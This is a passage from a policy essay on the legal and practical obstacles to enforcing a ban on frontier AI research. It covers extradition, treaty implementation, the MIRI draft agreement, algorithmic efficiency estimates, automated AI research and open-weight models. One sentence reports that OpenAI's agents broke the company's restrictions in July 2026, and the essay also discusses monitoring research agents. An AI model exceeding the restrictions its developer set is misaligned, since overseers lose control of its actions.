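A state can also regulate its own citizens wherever they are. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines against an American living in France who had ignored orders to come home and testify. The American chemical weapons statute covers Americans anywhere. But courts assume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so an AI ban would need a clause explicitly covering Americans abroad.

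A rule based on citizenship can work even when nobody is arrested. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Few of those employees risked extradition, but they presumably wanted to be able to return to the United States without facing prosecution.

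The most contested basis for applying a country's law to conduct abroad is the conduct's effects at home. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a federal appeals court applied American competition law to a deal that foreign companies had made abroad, because they meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might argue that AI research in any country affects all the others, but by that reasoning China could also charge an engineer in California. Governments dislike such claims when other governments make them. After Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong in 2020 that covers acts by foreigners anywhere, the United States, Britain, Canada and several other countries suspended their extradition agreements with the territory.

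### Extradition and dual criminality

The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but not with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large AI data centres. Under a typical treaty, American officials send a request through diplomatic channels. A court in the other country checks the suspect's identity, the evidence and whether the treaty covers the offence, and a minister usually makes the final decision. Many countries, including China and Brazil, refuse to extradite their own citizens.

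Most treaties also require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer worm spread from Manila to millions of computers. Investigators soon identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against releasing such a program. Prosecutors there dropped the case, and the United States could not extradite him for the same reason. The Philippines passed such a law that June, too late to use against him.

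Extradition doesn't require both countries to use the same name for the crime, so prosecutors can sometimes rely on a different offence. The United States accused Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, of misleading a bank about business in Iran, and asked Canada to extradite her. Canada no longer had matching sanctions on Iran, but in 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the alleged conduct could count as fraud in Canada. An AI developer might face extradition on similar grounds, but only if they had lied about a training run, for example to a foreign cloud provider.

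Meng's case also harmed Canada. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest in December 2018 and released them in September 2021, when American prosecutors made a deal that let her go home. Other cases take even longer. New Zealand police arrested the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom in January 2012 at the request of the United States, which accused him of large-scale copyright infringement. The justice minister did not sign his extradition order until August 2024.

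### An engineer who moves abroad

Suppose an American engineer leaves California the week a ban takes effect and joins a laboratory in a country where AI research is legal. That country has a modern extradition treaty with the United States. The engineer spends a year there developing a better training method.

If Congress has extended the ban to Americans abroad, prosecutors can charge an American engineer who does the research in another country. That country will refuse extradition, however, because the work is not a crime there. If the engineer were Canadian, American prosecutors could not rely on citizenship and would have to argue that the research affected the United States.

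Extradition might succeed if the engineer took a former employer's code, because stealing trade secrets is a crime in many countries. But under a rule that the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Rauscher* (1886), the United States could then try the engineer only for the offences covered by the extradition, so prosecutors could not add a charge of banned research.

Suppose instead that the engineer pays a friend in California to run experiments on chips there. Part of the crime now happens in the United States. The police can arrest the friend and seize the chips, but they still can't arrest the engineer.

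If the engineer travelled to a third country with its own ban, that country could arrest them at the airport, since dual criminality would no longer be an obstacle to extradition. However, when the crime was committed outside the requesting country, many treaties let the third country refuse unless it would punish its own citizens for the same conduct abroad. A treaty on AI could remove this difficulty by requiring every member to apply its ban to its citizens' work anywhere in the world. Fugitives would then have fewer places to travel as more countries joined.

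Some treaties, such as the 1970 convention against hijacking aircraft, require a country that finds a suspect to either extradite the person or send the case to its own prosecutors. The MIRI draft has no such rule. Since China and the United States have no extradition treaty, each would have to trust the other to punish its own offenders.

### Moving companies and computers

A small company can leave a country quickly. The AI start-up Manus attracted worldwide attention in March 2025 and had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore by that summer. A large company such as OpenAI would find it much harder to move, because its staff, investors and biggest data centres are mainly in the United States.

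Some companies work in several countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its engineers there would not break British law by continuing work that Congress had banned. Congress could order Google, the American parent, to stop funding the work. But Google might then sell the laboratory to a foreign buyer, unless the law also prohibited the sale.

A government can make relocation less profitable by closing its market. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers who offer models in the EU, wherever they trained them. Congress could similarly bar American companies from buying access to models trained abroad in breach of the ban's limits. This would hurt a company that sold chatbots to American businesses, but not one funded by a foreign government.

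Moving computing abroad takes longer than moving people. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take a year. But a developer who can rent existing computers abroad doesn't have to wait that long.

The developer can also divide the work among countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft's rule against assisting banned research would require each of the three governments to stop the part in its own country. If only one of the three had joined the agreement, the company could find a supplier elsewhere for that country's part.

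### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful test of whether a banned activity moves abroad, because researchers measured the result. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to update the currency's shared ledger, and the winners receive new coins. China had long been the largest mining country when it imposed the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the world's mining power from location data that groups of miners provide.

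| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported that by August the United States had become the largest Bitcoin mining country. Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why* noted that Kazakhstan's share had more than doubled since April. Some of the miners who had moved there soon faced repeated power cuts, after which Kazakhstan raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered operators.

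China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining reduced mining worldwide only briefly. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), total computing power fell to its lowest point in late June 2021, had almost recovered by late December and set a record in February 2022. American mining power grew by about two-thirds between August and January.

Some mining in China continued even when the country's reported share fell to zero. That share jumped from zero in August to 22% in September, which is too fast for miners to have built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many of them had probably kept working and used foreign internet connections to disguise their location. A government that judged an AI ban by declared data could likewise conclude that research had stopped when researchers had only stopped reporting it.

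China's ban on Bitcoin mining still stands, but miners have kept using cheap electricity in some provinces. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cites figures from a different tracker, Hashrate Index, which ranked China third by the end of October 2025, with 14% of the world's mining power.

When some Bitcoin miners shut down, those who remain earn more. The network adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks. In early July 2021, after China's crackdown on mining, the difficulty fell by about 28%, so miners elsewhere earned more coins with the same machines. A national AI ban would have a similar effect, because foreign developers could take over the customers and staff of the companies that had to stop.

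In other ways, frontier AI would be harder to move than Bitcoin mining. Mining machines can work separately in sheds with a slow internet connection, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips connected by very fast links. Chinese manufacturers could also sell mining machines almost anywhere, while the United States restricts exports of AI chips. The Bitcoin case is therefore a better guide to small experiments on a few chips than to the largest training runs. It also suggests a country can greatly reduce its own share of an activity without reducing the world total for long.

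### Treaties that require criminal laws

A treaty normally binds governments, so to restrict private conduct it has to require them to pass laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the member itself to do. Members must back the prohibition with criminal penalties and apply it to their citizens abroad.

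Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not finished passing the laws it requires. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, relies on what governments tell it. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows that 166 of the 193 members had reported passing a law by July 2025. The other 27 had no law or had not reported one, although 25 of them had at some point told the OPCW about a draft. Only 130 members had covered all the basic requirements, up from 107 in 2013. Only 132 fully applied their criminal law to citizens abroad, and nine more did so in part.

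Chemical weapons have few defenders, and these countries have had 28 years to pass laws against them. Governments would probably take at least as long to legislate an AI ban that many of them doubted. Gaps in the law would matter less in countries without chips or experts, but a researcher looking for somewhere to work would choose a country partly because its laws had gaps.

An AI treaty would also have to change more often. In June 2020 the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals grew to include the Novichok family of nerve agents. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 members that the changes had taken effect in national law. Another 12 were still working on them, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not provided the information. Some national laws refer to the convention's list, while others copy it and may need to be amended each time it changes.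 The MIRI draft would let the Technical Body's director immediately change a compute threshold or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days in an emergency. The change would expire before most countries had updated their criminal law.

The United Nations Security Council can act without waiting for countries to join a treaty. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every UN member to have effective laws against private groups making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roughly 185 of the 193 members have sent at least one report to the committee that monitors the resolution. But a report can describe laws that are full of gaps, and the committee has no power to punish a country that does not comply.

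A similar Security Council resolution on superintelligence would bind countries that refused to join the MIRI agreement. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto it, so a deal between the United States and China alone would not be enough.

### The Khan network in court

The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 soon after the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network had suppliers and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 Western authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia.

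Khan never faced trial for the sales, since Pakistan pardoned him and would not let foreign investigators question him. Malaysia used a security law to detain Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, the Sri Lankan businessman who arranged production at the factory, and released him in 2008 without trial. In South Africa, the engineer Gerhard Wisser pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence. After an earlier trial collapsed, a German court sentenced another engineer, Gotthard Lerch, to five and a half years in prison.

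Switzerland prosecuted Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had worked for the network. Members of the family had also helped the CIA. The Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence in 2007, saying it contained dangerous weapons designs. In 2012 the three men received sentences short enough that, given the time already spent in custody, none had to return to prison.

Almost nine years passed between the ship and the last of these sentences for helping to spread nuclear weapons. Prosecutors in an AI case would face many of the same obstacles. Suspects may also be informants, governments may not want to reveal secrets in court, and a country may regard its best scientist as a hero. The arrests still helped to break up the network, even where the punishments were light.

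### The patchwork of cloning laws

Countries can also ban research without a common treaty, as they have done with human cloning. In Britain, anyone who places a cloned embryo in a woman faces up to 10 years in prison, but scientists with a licence can clone embryos for research. Germany forbids both. The United States has no federal ban because the Senate never adopted the bills that the House of Representatives passed in 2001 and 2003, though some states have their own laws.

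The UN tried and failed to write a treaty against human cloning. Nearly every government wanted to outlaw the birth of cloned babies, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34. Talks on AI could fail in the same way if every government opposed superintelligence but some also wanted to restrict much weaker systems.

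A few people took advantage of the gaps. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist from Kentucky, claimed in 2009 that he had placed cloned embryos in four women at a secret laboratory, reportedly in the Middle East. He said none of the pregnancies lasted. Nobody has ever verified the birth of a human clone.

This record is only weak evidence that a patchwork of AI bans would work. Cloning a person is difficult and dangerous, and few people would pay for it. Companies and governments expect enormous benefits from more capable AI, so many more of them would look for a country with no ban.

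### Countries outside the MIRI agreement

Under the MIRI draft, members would try to stop non-members by denying them hardware. Members would generally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make such chips. Members would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology, which manufacturers introduced around 2011, or anything finer. Most phones and laptops contain such chips, so a country that did not join could have trouble buying ordinary electronics. By default, it could still rent AI chips in a member country, where inspectors would monitor their use.

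Those restrictions give governments a strong reason to join, and Scher and colleagues would add security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. That is plausible for countries that import all their chips. Taiwan is a harder case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China opposes its joining international agreements as a state. The draft's commentary suggests an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which are open to international inspections even though Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

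If one member suspects another of cheating, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. Smaller members would not have this power and might resent that.

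The draft allows military force as a last resort, including against non-members. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for using it, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that did not agree to it. The draft justifies the force as self-defence, which the UN Charter allows after an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that a training run qualifies. Its commentary cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Attacking a data centre in a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous.

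Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea built them after leaving it. The nuclear treaty can still be worth having after a few such failures, but the AI treaty they propose could not be if they are right that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

They therefore make leaving difficult. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it worked on superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months' notice for a similar agreement, so that the leading signatories could leave in time to stay ahead if a non-member suddenly obtained enough chips to match them. The shorter period makes it easier to respond to outsiders but gives members less protection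 from each other. Governments that doubted the coalition could stop outsiders would probably insist on it.

### Sanders's export clause

Senator Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction would use export controls rather than a treaty to put pressure on other countries. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems to any country that lacks laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. The prohibition would cover only equipment that the buyer planned to use in an AI data centre or to train or run AI models on a large scale.

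Those laws would have to cover much more than safety, including government approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, a share of the profits for the public, and rules that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills. Probably no country has all of these laws, and the clause contains no exception for allies, so it would stop sales to Britain and Japan as well as China from the day the bill became law. The United States would not meet the standard either, since the moratorium is meant to make Congress pass those laws.

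This threat could be powerful because most AI developers abroad want Nvidia's chips. As written, though, the clause requires so much that many governments would look for other suppliers instead. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, but it would gain customers who currently have no reason to consider it. A narrower version might require other countries only to limit large training runs and give them a year to adopt the limit. American officials would also need to cover chips that go straight from Taiwan to a foreign buyer. They could use existing rules under which the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, but this would cause more quarrels with allies.

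### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

Critics such as Daniel Castro of ITIF argue that if the United States stopped, China would continue and take the lead. Estimates support the first step of this argument. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months and Scher and colleagues put it at six, and a criminal trial in the United States can easily take longer than either.

Chinese developers might slow down somewhat if American companies stopped. They learn from American research, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. They also have far fewer chips. But these disadvantages would only delay them, and they could hire some of the researchers the ban put out of work.

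A national ban is hard to defend unless it helps to bring about an international one. If nobody can control superintelligence, a Chinese system would be as deadly as an American one, and the United States would sacrifice a great deal for only a six-month delay. If developers can control it, the first country to build it might gain a decisive military advantage, and a ban in one country would be a serious mistake.

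Supporters of a ban reply that an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the capacity for frontier research. By Epoch AI's figures, the two have received roughly four-fifths of the AI computing power produced since 2022. The rest is spread over many countries, most of which depend on American chips. To control the supply of new chips, the two governments would also need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

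That reply is convincing about the largest training runs, but even Scher and colleagues expect such a deal to gain only a couple of years without worldwide enforcement. The reply also holds only if both governments would punish their own companies and not run covert projects.

Industry leaders say they would welcome a joint halt. The findings of the U.S. Senate moratorium bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. They also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Neither man has to do anything until that condition is met, but their statements would make it awkward for either company to oppose a treaty that met it.

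The United States and China are still far from such a treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment didn't require either country to give up any research, and no agreement between them yet limits AI training.

Congress could pass a ban that takes effect only when China adopts a comparable one. This would answer the objection about rivals and show Beijing that the offer was serious. But the condition might never be met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. It is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it.

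## How cheaper training and automated research weaken a ban

A ban that waited for China's agreement or a new president would apply to more advanced technology than today's. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could make a system like the MIRI draft unworkable by then. Better algorithms let people train a given model on fewer chips. As chips spread to more owners, inspectors have more places to search. With distributed training, separate clusters work on one model over a network, so a developer doesn't have to gather many chips in one building. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. AI systems that do research also make rules aimed at human researchers much less effective.

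### Which changes a government could reverse

Barnett rates each development by how easily governments could undo it.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners learn to defeat monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments lack the will to punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; international politics changes, for example through a US–China war |
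| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute; someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases a model that can keep itself running without people |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. A new government can accept inspections that its predecessor refused, but it can't make researchers forget a method. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and the rating for existing chips may be too pessimistic. Chips wear out, so a hidden stock would shrink if governments controlled new production. Better algorithms would partly offset this by making each remaining chip more useful.

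Distributed training would let violators combine small stocks of chips. If the connections between them caused no delay, 100 hidden clusters of 16 H100s each, the largest size the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could together reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, instead of the four years that one cluster would need. They would reach the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold in about five months. Real connections would slow them considerably. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he warns that skilled violators might disguise it.

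A growing supply of chips can also weaken a ban after it starts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop advancing their AI but keep installing computers. At first, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. If compute doubles every six months, then after two years of pause that country would need less than six months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stays worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The months are only illustrative because many of the inputs come from a fictional scenario, but the model shows why a limit on training should come with a limit on new chips.

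Delay also has some benefits, because inspectors need tools that can distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, and current versions are mostly prototypes. Barnett still recommends acting early, because nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He proposes chips that report their location, cloud rental instead of direct sales to small buyers, and controls that keep chipmaking in a few places. None of these steps forbids research, so people who oppose a ban could support them.

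### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly efficiency gain, *r*. If a model needs *C*₀ operations today and *r* stays constant, a developer could train an equally capable model after *t* years with

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives this as the level above which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their training runs. The number of operations needed would fall to the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years if *r* is 3, and in about 1.1 years if *r* is 60. It would reach the American bill's threshold in half the time in each case.

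A government could respond by lowering its limits every year. But if *r* is 3, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. Scher calculated the figure of 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took several capability levels and measured how fast the least training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the results is 60, but the median is 16. Scher himself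 expects 20, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

One reader of the full post called the method unreliable because its results for single capability levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. He also noted that developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. He still predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall about thirteenfold within a year, so the two men disagreed more about the method than about the speed.

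Scher measured how quickly developers match a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train small models on the answers of large ones. His figure is therefore more relevant to whether a violator could reproduce an existing dangerous model below the legal limit than to how soon someone could build the most capable model yet.

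In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now puts overall progress at about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. The MIRI draft lists selecting and generating data among its restricted methods, but inspectors could find data improvements harder to recognise than new code.

Some measured progress may also depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that known innovations explain less than a 100-fold gain in small experiments, while the estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Much of the difference comes from methods that help more at larger scale. A ban that stopped training runs from growing would keep developers from getting those larger gains, even if it didn't restrict research. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that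 algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take almost ten years.

### What a 90% cut in research would buy

Now suppose that a ban reduces research effort to a fraction *e* of its former level, and that the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to effort. The formula becomes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵉᵗ

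If *e* is 0.1, the top of Scher's speculative range for effort under an international ban, every period becomes ten times as long. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would then take about 42 years if *r* is 3, and about 11 years if *r* is 60. These figures are only illustrative, because progress may not be proportional to research effort.

Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine out of ten researchers might reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. Economists represent this by raising effort to a power λ below 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does the same. If λ were 0.5, cutting effort to 10% would leave about 32% of the progress. The two periods would shrink to about 13 years and 3.6 years.

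Other effects would slow progress further. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the estimates of *r* come from years in which the number of researchers was growing. Secret researchers would also lose access to large clusters for testing whether an idea works at scale, though it is unclear how much this would hurt them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well additional research labour can replace computing power. In its main model, labour replaces computing power easily, but in a version that accounts for the growing amount of computing power large experiments need, it hardly does so at all.

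Progress can also come suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could upset a government's timetable without warning.

### AI systems as researchers

A ban that removes most human researchers might still leave a good deal of research going if AI systems take over the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages came from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set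 the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human help.

These figures measure different things, and Tadepalli notes that it is unclear whether they are the right ones for predicting how fast AI will improve. Outside evidence is more limited. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that people who work on OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, added code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. This suggests AI is helping them, but writing more code does not necessarily mean discovering better training methods.

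A larger danger for a ban is that AI systems might improve their successors quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. A secret laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would benefit most from this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, for progress to keep accelerating this way, each one-point rise in Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual effect at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, but think it has been rising recently. Tadepalli's simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. Neither estimate is precise, but both make it risky to assume that research will stay at 10% of its former level. Even if AI systems only doubled the research effort that survived a ban, the 42 years would become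 21.

### Prosecuting people for their software's research

Because a state can't imprison an AI program, criminal penalties for automated research would deter only the people who own the chips and give the instructions. Automation could reduce the number of these people, leaving investigators with fewer to interview or recruit as whistleblowers, and prosecutors with fewer junior employees who might testify against the person in charge.

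The software's own records could replace some of that testimony. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay, because the hearsay rules cover only statements by people. By analogy, a jury could probably read an AI agent's notes on its experiments once prosecutors had shown that the notes were genuine. But an owner who expects a search can delete the notes, and an agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

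Automated research would make intent harder to prove. Suppose a company founder tells AI agents to make a customer-service model cheaper. Over a weekend they run hundreds of experiments and find a general training method that the law forbids anyone to develop. The founder neither asked for the method nor knew about it. OpenAI could make a similar defence about its agents' conduct in July 2026, because the agents broke the company's restrictions. A jury might convict the founder of recklessness if earlier agents had done the same, or of a knowing offence if he used the method after reading the results. A company's guilt normally depends on what its employees did, and courts have not treated software as an employee.

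Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by making it an offence to let AI systems do unsupervised AI research without a licence. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that someone knowingly started such a system, not what that person expected it to discover.

Scher points out that automation also helps enforcement in one respect, since intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. A government could, for example, record everything a research agent does. He suggests using automated filters to look for banned research in the prompts and outputs of AI systems, or letting chips run only approved models.

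The reply is strongest for agents working inside an AI company. On a public service, filtering an AI system's conversations would also mean scanning what users write, so their privacy would still need protection. Users might also disguise forbidden work, and the filters would not cover hidden chips. Scher considers secret data centres especially dangerous once AI systems can do the research, because a violator would then need computing power but no human experts.

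### Models that anyone can download

Such a violator might not have to train the first AI researcher. Several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Barnett notes that a few chips can run a frontier model, however many its developer needed to train it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the combined memory of 16 H100s. A person could therefore run one on a cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

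Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models already released. They count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open. Their draft therefore forbids using more than 10²³ further operations to modify an existing model. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would reach that limit in about five months, so someone could exceed it without a monitored data centre. The American bill's ban on possession would go further, but police would have to find copies that fit on a portable drive.

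Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The gap seems to have remained in 2026. In September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro and said the model led other open models. The difference in points doesn't translate directly into months.

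An effective ban would stop open-weight developers from catching up with the leading companies, so what the public could already download would depend largely on when the ban began. If a company built a model that could do AI research by itself, and an open model with the same ability followed three months later, Congress would have very little time to act. Even an agency that already had the power to make rules would normally need more than three months. A government that wanted to keep such models out of public hands would need to restrict their release before anyone had built one.
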